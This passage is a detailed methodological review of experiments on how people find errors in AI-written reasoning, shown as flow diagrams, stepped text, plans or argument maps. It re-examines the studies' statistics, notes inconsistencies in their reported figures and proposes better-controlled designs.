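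These judges also worked under better conditions than most reviewers. The screen showed a reference solution when one existed, and the project excluded people from undergraduate-level problems they were not qualified to judge. After several hundred proofs, the organisers added a summary of each proof by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was instructed not to give a verdict. To check whether the summaries influenced the judges, the organisers compared how often human verdicts matched o4-mini's own before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This suggests that the judges did not simply defer to the model, but the comparison could have missed a modest effect, such as judges reading a few familiar passages less closely because they already knew from the summary what to expect.

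Experts and automated graders also disagree about what kind of error a proof contains. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory test, measured two experts' agreement with a model judge using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement). The experts' kappas were 0.48 and 0.50 for one prompting method and 0.64 and 0.55 for another. On one topic, the experts mostly classified the errors as hallucinations, while the model attributed the same errors to a wrong algorithm. On another, the experts found two error types equally common, but the model reported only one of them. These differences also affect localisation, because a grader who sees an invented definition and a grader who sees a wrong method will often point to different lines.

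Studies of naturally occurring errors usually treat the expert's label as the truth and score readers against it. *IMProofBench* suggests a limit on those scores. If experts label faulty logic correctly about 79% of the time, even a perfect reader would appear to be wrong about one proof in five. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared expert grades with those of an automatic grader on 840 solutions to olympiad-style problems. It found a high correlation but recommends the automatic grader as a supplement to human verification. It adds that the automatic grader may detect nuances that human graders overlook. When an expert passes a proof and the automatic grader marks it down, someone therefore has to reread the proof to find out which was wrong.

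## Step controls, code views and flow diagrams for arithmetic solutions

The plain-text experiments varied what the text contained, while Zhou and colleagues kept the solution the same and varied how it was displayed. They showed arithmetic solutions to 125 undergraduates as plain text, as text that appears one step at a time, as pseudo-code (simplified program code written for people to read), or as a flow diagram. Readers of the diagram judged the most solutions correctly, and readers of plain text judged the fewest correctly. But the other three formats share several features that plain text lacks, so it is hard to say which of these features helped.

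### One solution in four formats

The problems came from GSM8K, a large collection of grade-school word problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote each solution, either correct or with a deliberate error, and tagged the facts from the question, the steps, the formulas, the calculations, the variables, the final answer and any faulty step. A model then combined the tagged solution with a fixed template to produce a web page in one of the four formats. All four versions of a faulty solution should therefore contain the same error in the same place.

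The bathroom floor solution, which wrongly converts 60 inches to 6 feet, shows how the formats differ. The plain-text page has the question at the top, then the solution in paragraphs with the formulas and calculations written out, then the answer. The reader works down the page and looks back at the question when necessary.

Stepped text, which the researchers call interactive chain of thought, divides the same solution into blocks that the reader moves through with forward and back buttons. A reader who reaches the conversion sees 60 ÷ 12 given as 6 and can object before the final answer appears.

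The code view names each quantity and puts each operation on its own line. On their project page, Zhou and colleagues write the conversion as `width_feet = width_inches / 12`. The line does not show the result, but a panel lists each variable's value and updates as the reader plays through the code, much like a debugger. The reader would see the width in feet become 6. Unlike the other two interactive formats, the code view does not hide the later steps.

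The flow diagram has a box for each quantity and an arrow for each operation, and runs from left to right. An arrow marked "÷12" leads from "60 in" to "6 ft", another leads from "120 in" to "10 ft", and both results lead to the area. The reader can check one arrow at a time and see which later values depend on it. Buttons reveal the diagram step by step, and explanatory text is underneath.

All three interactive formats keep the question in a panel on the left and show the solution on the right. A short summary of the given values appears below the question. Each variable has its own colour across the question, the summary and the solution.

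Converting a solution from one format to another can change it slightly. The sentence "60 inches is 6 feet" doesn't show what caused the error, but a diagram has to label the arrow with a number, so it shows either a wrong divisor or a right divisor with a wrong result. The tags reduce this difference because the plain text in the study also includes formulas and calculations. But a model still writes the final page and can leave something out. The project page has a short stepped-text example for the bathroom floor that uses a length of 10 feet in its last step without ever calculating it, while the code and the diagram beside it both include the length. This example is a demonstration and may not have been a test item, but such an omission would have counted as a missing step in the experiment.

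### The experiment

The researchers took 50 problems for each of the nine error types and another 50 for error-free solutions, all with four to seven steps. This gave 500 solutions, or 2,000 pages across the four formats. They recruited 129 students through class announcements at two US universities. All had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school. Each student worked in a classroom, using a web browser, and saw one randomly assigned format.

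Each student judged ten solutions from the pool, one with each type of error and one that was sound. They could move back and forth within a solution for as long as they liked, but could not change an answer after submitting it. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire.

After plotting completion times, the researchers decided to exclude four students whose times were unusually short or long. This left 125 students, about thirty per format.

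The first three columns of figures in the table are the paper's averages. "Detection" is the share of all ten solutions that students judged correctly, so it includes the sound one and is not a hit rate. The last column gives the range of hit rates consistent with each detection score, from the lowest, if nobody flagged the sound solution, to the highest, if everybody did.

| Format | Detection | Localisation | Seconds per solution | Possible hit rate |
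|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 | 70.6–81.7% |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 | 78.4–89.6% |
| Code view | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 | 80.6–91.7% |
| Flow diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 | 84.0–95.1% |

The ranges for plain text and the diagram do not overlap, so diagram readers must have flagged more of the faulty solutions on average, regardless of how they judged the sound ones. They also took no longer than plain-text readers.

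### Which differences are reliable

Readers of each interactive format did significantly better than plain-text readers on both detection and localisation. The researchers compared formats in pairs with the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every reader of one format with every reader of the other and counts how often each has the higher score, with a tie adding one half. This count is called U. With about thirty people per group, the reported U values mean that a plain-text reader beat a diagram reader in roughly a quarter of the pairings and a stepped-text reader in roughly a third. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value for detection was 0.003 for the diagram, 0.023 for the code view and 0.047 for stepped text. The last is so close to the usual limit of 0.05 that excluding different students might have changed whether it was significant.

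The three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. Detection was five percentage points higher with the diagram than with stepped text, a difference of half a solution out of ten. The data can't show that a diagram is better than stepped text, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a real difference of that size.

The averages also suggest that much of the diagram's advantage over plain text is not specific to diagrams. Detection was 12.1 points higher with the diagram than with plain text, and 7.1 points higher with stepped text. For localisation, the gains over plain text were 19.1 points with the diagram and 13.2 with stepped text.

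No single error type showed a significant difference between formats. There is too little data to support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the benefits apply to different types of error, although, as they point out, the interactive formats had higher scores for most types. Each student judged one solution of each type, which gives about thirty yes-or-no judgments per type in each format. If the formats differed on one type by as much as they did overall (73.5% against 85.6%), the gap would be only about 1.2 standard errors and would normally go undetected. The benefit could be spread evenly over the nine types or come mostly from two or three of them. There is also too little data to tell whether keeping the question in view helps readers notice a wrong context value more than it helps them notice a missing step.

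The paper also reports the same Kruskal–Wallis result, H(3) = 13.12, p = 0.004, for the overall comparison of the four formats on detection, localisation and time. Three different measures would hardly ever agree to two decimal places, so at least two of these results are probably copying mistakes. The result for time is the least credible, because the average times differ by at most seven seconds and their standard deviations are around 40 seconds. A rough calculation gives a statistic of about 0.5 if the standard deviations describe variation between people, and about 5 if they describe variation between single judgments. Both are below 7.8, the value needed for significance at the 5% level. The pairwise tests found no significant differences in time, as the heading of that part of the results states, but the abstract still presents faster checking as a finding.

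The localisation comparison of stepped text with plain text has U = 300.8, which is impossible because U counts wins and half-wins and so must end in .0 or .5. The paper also says that the 2,000 pages correspond to 300 solutions in each format, but 2,000 divided by four is 500. None of these errors shows that the averages are wrong, and the pairwise results for detection fit the averages well. But readers would need the raw data to rely on the exact p-values.

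### A reader who marks everything wrong

A student who pressed "incorrect" for all ten solutions would score 90% for detection, which is higher than any group's average. A careful student who caught eight of the nine errors and accepted the sound solution would also score 90%. The detection score can't distinguish these two students, and it increases whenever a format makes people more inclined to object to any solution, faulty or sound.

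This tendency could explain the whole difference between plain text and the diagram. Nine solutions in ten are faulty, so if plain-text readers flag 72% of faulty solutions and 13% of sound ones, their detection score is 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 87 = 73.5%, exactly the reported figure. If diagram readers flag 87% of faulty solutions and 28% of sound ones, their score is 0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 72 = 85.5%, within a tenth of a point of the reported figure. Both groups would then have a sensitivity (d') of 1.71, meaning they are equally good at telling faulty solutions from sound ones, but diagram readers are more willing to flag a solution. These rates are hypothetical, but they fit the reported averages. The paper plots accuracy on the sound solutions separately, but with about thirty judgments of sound solutions per format, rates of 13% and 28% would mean about four false alarms against eight, a difference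 chance could easily produce.

Localisation is a better measure than detection because a student who marks every solution incorrect still has to identify the faulty step. With four to seven steps, a random guess is right between 14% and 25% of the time, and every group did far better than that. The gap between plain text and the diagram is also wider for localisation than for detection. If diagram readers had only been marking more solutions incorrect on vague suspicion, they would have picked the wrong step in many of those extra cases, and the gap should have been narrower.

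It isn't clear whether the localisation percentages are shares of all nine faulty solutions or only of those the student marked as incorrect. If they cover all nine, plain-text readers correctly identified the wrong step in 5.9 solutions and diagram readers in 7.7. If they cover only the marked ones, the possible hit rates in the table imply between 4.2 and 4.9 solutions for plain text and between 6.4 and 7.3 for the diagram. The difference is roughly two solutions in favour of the diagram either way, so the main result does not depend on which interpretation is correct.

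Correctly locating an error still does not rule out a difference in willingness to object. A reader who half-notices the odd conversion in step 3 may let it pass because the rest looks fine. The same reader, if more willing to object, would flag the solution and correctly name step 3 without having seen anything more. The share of faulty solutions adds to the problem, because after several in a row students may assume that the next one is faulty too and keep searching until they find something. Layout may also make an error easier to report, not just easier to see, because a reader of numbered blocks can type the right number more easily than one who has to decide where each step in a paragraph begins and ends.

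A balanced set would have been feasible. At the reported speeds, nine faulty and nine sound solutions would take 17 to 19 minutes instead of about ten, which is short enough for a classroom experiment. Zhou and colleagues could also have kept to ten solutions by showing each student five faulty and five sound ones and varying the error types between students. No student would then have seen all nine error types, but showing every student all nine was of little use with so few judgments of each type.

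### What the interactive formats have in common

Even if the interactive formats help people see errors, the experiment does not show which feature is responsible. All three interactive formats have a side panel, a summary, colours and playback controls, while the plain text has none of these. Comparing plain text with the diagram therefore tests those four features and the diagram's layout at once. The researchers attribute the diagram's result to its two-dimensional layout, which they say makes the logic easier to follow. This may be true, but the side panel could produce the same result by saving readers from scrolling up to the question. Elsewhere, the researchers credit the playback controls and summaries with helping students focus on relevant steps instead of reading the whole explanation.

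The summary is the most serious difference because it adds information. The plain-text page has no summary, although the researchers describe the interactive formats as retaining the content of the plain text in a new arrangement. For the bathroom floor, the summary reads "Width: 10 tiles × 6 inches" and "Length: 20 tiles × 6 inches", and then states the goal. These lines already set up the two multiplications that begin the solution. If the solution contained the wrong context value 12 × 6, a reader could catch it by comparing two short lines, without working through the question.

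This help may also be less reliable outside the experiment. The seeded errors are in the solution steps, so the summary was presumably correct and students could check the steps against it. In ordinary use, the same model would write both. If it misread the floor's width as 12 tiles, the same mistake would probably appear in the summary, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

The three formats also differ in the features they supposedly share. The code view has playback controls but shows all its lines from the start, while the other two reveal one step at a time. The diagram has text beneath it, so its readers had two versions of the solution. Some may have found errors in the text and hardly used the diagram. The system recorded every click on the controls, so the records could at least show whether students who went back to earlier steps found more errors.

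Sun and colleagues varied when a complete rationale appeared, not whether readers could go through it step by step, and they measured how often people accepted the answer. Their results therefore don't show whether step control matters.

### What the participants thought of the formats

Students rated the format they used on a seven-point scale. The diagram was rated highest both for helping them understand the solution and for making errors easier to identify. Stepped text and plain text were rated lower on both questions, although stepped-text readers identified the faulty step much more often than plain-text readers. A format can therefore help people find errors without their feeling that it helped.

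The diagram again came first on overall satisfaction, but stepped text was students' top choice for studying mathematics. The paper and the project page differ on engagement. In the paper, the code view has the highest rating, followed by stepped text and then the diagram, but on the project page Zhou and colleagues report that the diagram came first, at 73%.

Students who used an interactive format rated their satisfaction higher than students who used plain text. The researchers conclude that users prefer interactive formats to plain text, but each student used only one format, so nobody in the experiment compared two.

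Students who used an interactive format also rated its individual features. The table shows the percentage who gave each feature a neutral or positive rating.

| Feature | Stepped text | Code view | Flow diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question beside the solution | 79% | 74% | 85% |
| Summary of the values | 74% | 69% | 85% |
| Colours for variables | 74% | 81% | 85% |
| One step at a time | 82% | 57% | 97% |

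The lowest figure, 57%, is for showing one step at a time in the code view, which lacked that feature. These students may have been rating the playback controls or guessing what the question meant. The diagram has the highest rating for every feature, including the side panel and the summary, which all three formats had, so students who liked the diagram may have rated everything about it more highly. The ratings therefore can't replace an experiment that adds or removes one feature at a time.

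### An experiment that would separate the features

The features most worth separating are step control and diagram layout. An experiment could combine them in four groups.

| | Whole solution visible | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Group A | Group B |
| Diagram | Group C | Group D |

All four groups would have the same side panel, summary and colours. The diagram groups would have no explanatory text under the diagram. Earlier steps would stay visible in groups B and D so that readers could still notice contradictions between steps. Groups B and D should do better than A and C if step control helps, and groups C and D should do better than A and B if the layout helps. If all four do equally well, the advantage in the original experiment probably came from the features they share. A fifth group with the original plain-text page would test this directly.

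Each student would judge eighteen solutions in random order, nine of them sound and nine faulty, with one faulty solution per error type. A student who marked every solution wrong would score 50%. With thirty students per group, each format would have 270 judgments of sound solutions instead of thirty, enough to estimate its false-alarm rate and to compare sensitivity to errors separately from readiness to call a solution wrong. The researchers would score localisation as the share of all faulty solutions in which students identified the wrong step, and would number the steps the same way in every format.

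This arrangement also uses participants efficiently, because every student contributes to both comparisons. If students' detection scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, which is a guess, an experiment would need a little over 200 students for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of either feature. It would need about four times as many to detect whether step control helps five points more with a diagram than with text. The original 125 students would be enough only for larger effects.

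A second experiment could test the summary by giving some readers a correct one, some a summary that misreads the question in the same way as the solution, and some no summary. If readers with the faulty summary caught fewer wrong context values than readers with none, the summary would be harmful whenever a model misreads the question. All of this concerns school arithmetic, where a reader can redo the calculation for every arrow in the diagram. Zhou and colleagues expect their design principles to carry over to tasks such as spreadsheet analysis and medical diagnosis, but they did not test this, and later studies of other structured displays had different results.

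## Plans, subproblems and argument maps

Zhou and colleagues changed how a page displayed arithmetic solutions, but a model can also build structure into its writing, for example by stating a plan before it calculates or by splitting the question into smaller ones. Lim and colleagues compared six forms of written reasoning, and readers located wrong steps more often in a simple chain of thought than in the other forms, including plans and templates. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested diagrams of arguments, which improved people's decisions on verbal puzzles but worsened them on visual ones.

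### Six ways to write out a solution

Lim and colleagues gave GPT-5 each problem with six different prompts. The table shows what each form might look like for the bathroom floor.

| Form | What the model does | On the tile floor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answers the bare question | "50 square feet" |
| Simple chain | Thinks "step by step", as the prompt asks | The five steps from 10 × 6 = 60 inches to 5 × 10 = 50 |
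| Sampled chains with a vote | Solves the problem five times and takes the commonest answer | Four chains end in 50 and one in 60, so the answer is 50 |
| Plan then solution | States a plan, then carries it out | "Plan: find both sides in feet, then multiply. Solution: 60 inches is 5 feet…" |
| Subproblems | Splits the question up and answers the parts in order | "How wide is it in feet? 5. How long? 10. What is the area? 50." |
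| Reusable template | Fetches a general method and fills in the details | "For a rectangle, put both sides in one unit and multiply. Here, 5 × 10 = 50." |

The six forms differ in wording and content as well as layout, so the results of Lim and colleagues compare styles of writing rather than displays of one solution. The prompt for the plan includes an instruction to calculate carefully, while the prompt for sampled chains includes several worked examples. The template form draws on a library that began with 21 types of mathematics problem, although a third of the test problems were factual questions. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between the forms may come from the prompts.

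The 50 participants came from classes at Oregon State University. Each worked on one kind of problem: school arithmetic, factual questions that draw on several passages, or logic and symbol puzzles. They read three problems, each in all six forms and in random order. They answered questions about the structure of the reasoning on one problem, looked for errors on another, and rated their trust on the third, so the results on errors come from a single problem per person.

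### Finding the wrong step

The study's appendix gives the counts behind the percentages. The second-last column of the table below shows correctly located errors as a share of all faulty traces, including those that readers missed. One row has more judgments than the others because its participants each judged three sampled chains.

| Form | Faulty traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Right step, if the reader named one | Right step, all faulty traces | Votes for "most helpful" |
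|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 57.7% | 3 |
| Simple chain | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 87.5% | 11 |
| Sampled chains | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65.2% | 0 |
| Plan then solution | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50.0% | 13 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73.1% | 11 |
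| Reusable template | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44.4% | 7 |

Readers flagged more than 90% of the faulty traces in every form, and the simple chain had the lowest hit rate by a trivial margin. Detection may have been this easy because everyone saw the same problem in six forms, some faulty and some sound. A reader who saw an answer of 50 square feet in one version and 60 in the next would know that one was wrong without checking any steps. In 148 of the 153 cases where readers named a step in a faulty trace, they said the error changed the final answer, so comparing answers would usually have worked. A reviewer at work normally sees only one version and can't make this comparison.

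Localisation differed much more between formats. Readers who named a step in a faulty simple chain were right 95.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for subproblems, 57.1% for the plan and 52.2% for the template. Lim and colleagues report no significance tests. If the judgments are treated as independent, Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.004 for the simple chain against the plan and 0.002 against the template, so chance is an unlikely explanation for these gaps. The five-point gap between the simple chain and subproblems is too small to show a real difference, since only one reader in 22 and two in 21 chose the wrong step.

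But many readers judged very few errors. Lim and colleagues seeded errors into three arithmetic problems and three logic problems in every form, so the plan form had only six faulty traces, with about four readers each. Debatable labels on two of those traces could account for nearly all of the nine wrong choices. Plans and templates make disputes over labels likely because they can state the same thing twice. Suppose a plan includes the false statement that 60 inches is 6 feet, and the solution repeats it. The first wrong step is in the plan, but a reader might reasonably point to the calculation that uses it.

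The answers about error types also suggest that readers and researchers saw the plan errors differently. None of the 12 readers who located the error in a plan chose the type the researchers had assigned, whereas 10 of the 21 who located it in the simple chain did. Readers may have misunderstood the errors, or the researchers may have used the labels in a way that few readers would. It's impossible to tell which from this study, because no second group checked the labels.

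The 60% for the direct answer is even harder to interpret, because this form is supposed to contain no reasoning and so should have no steps to choose from. GPT-5 may have written some reasoning anyway, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that seeding errors works poorly for this form.

### How little the false-alarm rates establish

Lim and colleagues stress that readers raised false alarms about 2.7 times as often with subproblems (5 of 24, or 20.8%) as with the simple chain (2 of 26, or 7.7%). If three more people had objected to a sound simple chain, its rate would have been 19.2%, the same as the plan's.

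Fisher's test comparing the simple chain with subproblems gives p = 0.24. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 1% to 25% for the simple chain and about 7% to 42% for subproblems. The true rates could be equal, or subproblems could produce many times more false alarms. Some of these alarms may not have been objections, because the researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as flagging the trace.

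The mix of problems also differed between formats. For factual questions, Lim and colleagues put errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so everyone who worked on these questions saw an error-free simple chain. If a third of the participants worked on them, about 17 of the 26 error-free simple chains dealt with factual questions. Fewer of the error-free subproblem traces did, because some of the factual ones contained errors. A difference in false alarms could therefore reflect the subject rather than the format. Comparing the simple chain with the plan is fairer because their errors were in the same problems, but their false alarm rates, 2 in 26 and 5 in 26, do not differ significantly (p = 0.42).

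Even if the rates are taken at face value, they suggest that readers differed across formats more in their willingness to object than in their skill. For the simple chain, the sensitivity d' is 2.81 and the criterion c is 0.02. For the plan, d' is 2.60 and c is −0.43, and the template is similar (2.72 and −0.42). Readers of the plan and the template flagged slightly more of everything, faulty or sound. This interpretation is tentative because there were so few judgments.

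### What participants said they preferred

According to Lim and colleagues, people prefer plans and subproblems although simple chains serve them better. But participants were almost evenly split on which format was most helpful, with 13 votes for the plan and 11 each for the simple chain and subproblems. Over eight more specific questions, they chose the simple chain most often (91 times, compared with 87 for the plan and 83 for subproblems).

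Readers' opinions about finding errors matched their results quite well. Sixteen people said the simple chain made it easiest to detect a wrong step, 9 chose subproblems and 6 chose the plan. For seeing where the reasoning went wrong, 13 found subproblems easiest and 10 the simple chain. Readers located more than 90% of the errors they tried to locate in each of these two formats.

The answers about confidence are better evidence of a mismatch. Sixteen people said that the plan helped them feel most confident when deciding whether to trust the reasoning, and 15 said the same of subproblems, but only 4 named the simple chain. People shown the plan pointed to the wrong step almost half the time, so if it also makes them confident, it would be a poor basis for sign-off. However, this argument depends on the disputed localisation figures, and the ratings of single traces favoured the simple chain.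 On a five-point scale, participants said they would rely on it most (4.04, against 3.88 for the plan) and found it easiest to understand (4.12, against 3.62).

Lim and colleagues also warn that participants had high trust in the forms they preferred and little wish to verify them. On a scale from 1 (would definitely verify) to 5 (would not verify), the plan scored 2.64 and the simple chain 2.44, with standard deviations of about 1.4. This difference is too small to support the warning. The ratings also came from the trust problem, and the researchers describe seeding errors only for the error-finding problem, so high trust may have been justified.

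### Argument maps for verbal and visual puzzles

An argument map is a diagram in which each box holds one claim and each arrow shows that one claim supports or opposes another. Wang and colleagues built a system called Graphionale that turns a model's explanation into such a map. One of their examples is a puzzle about when a person could have gone to a park. Witnesses saw the person walking towards the Statue of Liberty from 5 to 6 a.m. and driving to a water park from 6 to 7. In the map, each sighting is an objection to one possible time, and the conclusion is the time that remains.

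GPT-5.4 wrote the map, and the system then derived both a diagram and a text from it. The text contained the same claims under headings and bullet points. Using one map for both versions controls content much better than using six separate prompts, but the versions still differ in more than layout. Boxes in the diagram show a shortened phrase and reveal the full sentence only when the reader points at them, so someone who never does this reads less than someone with the text. Readers can also collapse and expand branches.

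The experiment had 204 participants, recruited online in the United States. Each saw either maps or text, and either verbal or visual puzzles, which made four groups of 46 to 57 people. The easy verbal puzzles were about possible times, as in the park example. In the hard ones, people had to put seven objects in order from clues or track seven objects through a series of swaps. The visual puzzles were grids of shapes that follow hidden rules, with one shape missing.

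Participants answered each of 15 puzzles alone, then read the model's explanation and gave a final answer. Five of the explanations argued for a wrong answer because the researchers had asked the model to justify an incorrect option. These explanations had no error seeded at a known step, and participants did not have to name a wrong step. The experiment therefore measures detection through the final answer and does not directly measure localisation.

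The table shows how results changed when people had maps instead of text. Wang and colleagues report the figures that have a decimal place. The other three are calculated from the interaction effects in their statistical model, and none of those effects was significant.

| Outcome | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer (over-trust) | −14.4 points | about +11 points |
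| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Rejected a right answer | about +3 points | +18.6 points |
| Accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones (all puzzles) | about +3 points | −16.5 points |

On verbal puzzles, map readers rejected many more wrong answers and hardly any more right ones, so the maps probably helped people tell good explanations from bad. This is stronger evidence than Zhou and colleagues have for their flow diagram, because every participant here judged ten sound explanations instead of one. The effects are modest, however. The p-values are 0.033 for over-trust and 0.040 for corrections, and appropriate decisions rose by only about three points overall, because two thirds of the explanations were sound.

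On visual puzzles, people with argument maps rejected more right answers and, if anything, accepted more wrong ones. A change in how readily people accept answers can't increase both kinds of error.

On verbal puzzles, maps helped mostly with the hard ones, where they cut over-trust by 19.9 points and raised corrections by 18.2. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that maps don't help on easy puzzles is too strong, because each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong explanation. If the overall figures weight easy and hard puzzles equally, as averages of this type usually do, over-trust on the easy puzzles fell by about 9 points and corrections rose by about 7. With 107 judgments in total, the study could easily miss effects of that size.

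### Ratings that ran against performance

Participants rated their experience on seven-point scales. On verbal puzzles, map readers were less satisfied than text readers (by 0.76 points), found the explanations less usable (0.72) and felt they had learned less (0.82). On visual puzzles, where maps did harm, map readers were more satisfied (0.74), felt more engaged (0.99) and rated the explanations more helpful (0.68). Maps felt more demanding on both kinds of puzzle.

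Wang and colleagues describe this as people preferring the format that helps them less. As in the study by Zhou and colleagues, no participant compared two formats, and ratings may reflect what people thought of the explanation as much as its display. Participants' comments support this possibility. Among people who had maps for verbal puzzles, 22.8% tied their confidence in the design to whether the model's reasoning was accurate, compared with 5.9% for visual puzzles. One of them wrote that after the first mistake they no longer trusted the AI to give a correct answer. If maps exposed more errors, that would explain their lower ratings. An organisation that chose its review screen by user satisfaction could then end up with the format in which reviewers notice the fewest mistakes.

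### People who enjoy hard thinking

Before the puzzles, participants answered four questions about how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. People who scored higher showed a larger fall in over-trust with maps, but also a larger rise in rejections of right answers. Both interactions were significant across verbal and visual puzzles combined (p = 0.009 and p = 0.032). Need for cognition did not significantly change how maps affected corrections or the overall share of appropriate decisions.

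Wang and colleagues' figures support the claim that argument maps make people who enjoy thinking more critical of all explanations, right or wrong. This is narrower than their own view, that maps work only for readers who make the effort.

When the verbal group was split at the median by how much people enjoyed thinking, over-trust fell by 19.5 points in the upper half and did not change reliably in the lower half. This gives the researchers' view only limited support, because a significant result in one half and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the halves differ, especially with about 50 people in each. The researchers also write that only the upper half corrected more errors, although the result for that half was not quite significant (p = 0.052). It would be premature to use a personality questionnaire to decide which reviewers get maps and which get text.

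### When a diagram matches the check

Wang and colleagues use an older theory of diagrams to explain why maps helped on one kind of puzzle and harmed on the other. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) distinguish two ways in which a text and a diagram can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is just as quick and easy from the other. A diagram can therefore help without adding information, by making some inferences quicker and easier.

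Larkin and Simon divide the work of using a text or diagram into search, recognition and inference. Search means finding the pieces that belong together, recognition means noticing that they fit a rule the reader knows, and inference means applying the rule to get new information. Diagrams mainly help with search and recognition. In the written version of one of their examples, a mechanics problem with three pulleys and two weights, facts about one rope are scattered over several sentences, so the solver has to search for them. In a sketch, the solver can follow the rope from one weight to the next pulley and find the relevant facts along the way.

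To check a step in a trace, a reader also has to find the information it depends on. For the last step of the floor calculation in plain text, this means finding the width and the length in earlier lines. In a flow diagram, arrows from both values meet at the area, so the two numbers and the multiplication are in one place. In an argument map of a logic puzzle, a reader who doubts that only one time remains can follow the arrows to see which objection removed each alternative.

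In the visual puzzles, the reader has to compare a claim with the shapes in the grid. An example in the researchers' prompt describes shading that changes from 31 to 59 to 87 on a grey scale. The map puts this claim next to other claims, but the reader needs to see it next to the shapes. Participants asked for colours and highlights on the puzzle itself, as did 27.3% of those who commented on the text version.

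Larkin and Simon note that every diagram makes some inferences easy, but nothing guarantees that these are the useful ones. They also argue that a diagram helps only people who know how to use it. A strong chess player sees an open file (a column of empty squares that a piece can travel along) where a beginner sees separate squares. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, but a student who doesn't know how to infer anything from a diagram has little reason to draw one. Reviewers new to argument maps may have the same problem, and a short tutorial like the one in the Graphionale experiment may not fix it.

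The kinds of error in the explanations also fit the theory. Before the main experiment, two coders examined 60 explanations that argued for wrong answers. Half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, mostly in verbal puzzles. Another 43% relied on false or invented evidence, especially in visual puzzles. A map displays the links between boxes, where wrong conclusions are drawn, but readers have to look elsewhere to find out whether the evidence inside a box is false. The benefit of a map may therefore depend on the type of error, not on whether the puzzle uses words or pictures. Verbal puzzles with explanations based on false evidence would test this, because the theory predicts that a map would help little there.

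The theory explains why maps might fail to help on visual puzzles, but not why they did worse than text, since text is just as unlike the shapes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the map made people feel they understood the explanation, and that this feeling replaced checking. As evidence, they report that map readers spent 28.2 seconds on each visual puzzle, against 36.7 for text readers. But people who feel they understand an explanation should accept more of its answers, and map readers rejected many more of the right answers than text readers did.

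On puzzles with a wrong explanation, corrections fell by 23 points, while acceptance of the wrong answer rose by about 11. The other 12 points or so must come from people who rejected the model's answer but chose a different wrong one. Another possibility is that the text's full sentences taught readers the rules of the grid even when its conclusion was wrong, and the map's shortened phrases did not. Testing a map with full sentences in its boxes would show whether the shortening or the layout caused the drop in corrections.

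The theory deserves only limited credit. Larkin and Simon analysed how problem solvers could use a diagram, but did not test how people find mistakes in someone else's reasoning. Scaife and Rogers, in *External Cognition*, repeat a 1992 remark that nobody had a clear idea of how pictures help people understand text, and extend it to any use of graphics for learning or problem solving. Wang and colleagues expected before their experiment that maps would help less on visual puzzles, which counts in the theory's favour, but they had not predicted that maps would do harm.

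### Three display experiments compared

The experiments by Zhou, Lim and Wang and their colleagues seem to contradict one another. The table compares their designs.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge arithmetic solutions and name the wrong step | Find the wrong step in arithmetic, factual or logic problems | Answer verbal or visual puzzles with a model's explanation |
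| Share of wrong items | 9 in 10 | About half (3 in 10 for sampled chains) | 5 in 15 |
| What varied | Layout, with a side panel, summary, colours and controls in all formats but plain text | Prompts, and so wording, content and order | Text or map, with shortened phrases and collapsible branches in the map |
| Sample | 125 students, one format each | 50 students, all six forms each | 204 online participants, one format and one kind of puzzle each |
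| Result | Flow diagram highest, plain text lowest | Simple chain highest for localisation, little difference in detection | Maps better on verbal puzzles, worse on visual ones |

The most obvious conflict is over ordinary step-by-step text, which came last when Zhou and colleagues compared it with interactive pages and first when Lim and colleagues compared it with other kinds of text. The conflict comes mostly from the experiments' designs. Neither experiment compared a flow diagram with a plan or a template. Lim and colleagues also showed the simple chain as separate steps beside the problem, so it looked more like the stepped text of Zhou and colleagues than like their paragraphs. The two results are compatible, because a simple chain may be easier to check than a plan and easier still on an interactive page.

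The localisation percentages are not comparable either, because the simple-chain readers had shorter traces and could compare several versions of one problem.

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues collected enough judgments of sound solutions to show whether structure increases false alarms, in which readers object to sound reasoning. In the Graphionale experiment, each group judged several hundred sound explanations. Maps increased false alarms on visual puzzles but had no clear effect on verbal ones, so the evidence does not support a general claim that structure causes false alarms.

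The reversal between verbal and visual puzzles is the disagreement most likely to be real, because it occurred within one experiment that assigned people at random and used the same software throughout, and the difference between the two effects was significant on all four measures. The result is good evidence that the effect of a display depends on the material. It is weak evidence about which other material would behave like the visual puzzles, because the experiment used three types of verbal puzzle but only one type of visual puzzle, and the errors in them differed. A chart, a scan or a floor plan might behave the same way, because the reviewer also has to compare what the model wrote with something outside the trace.

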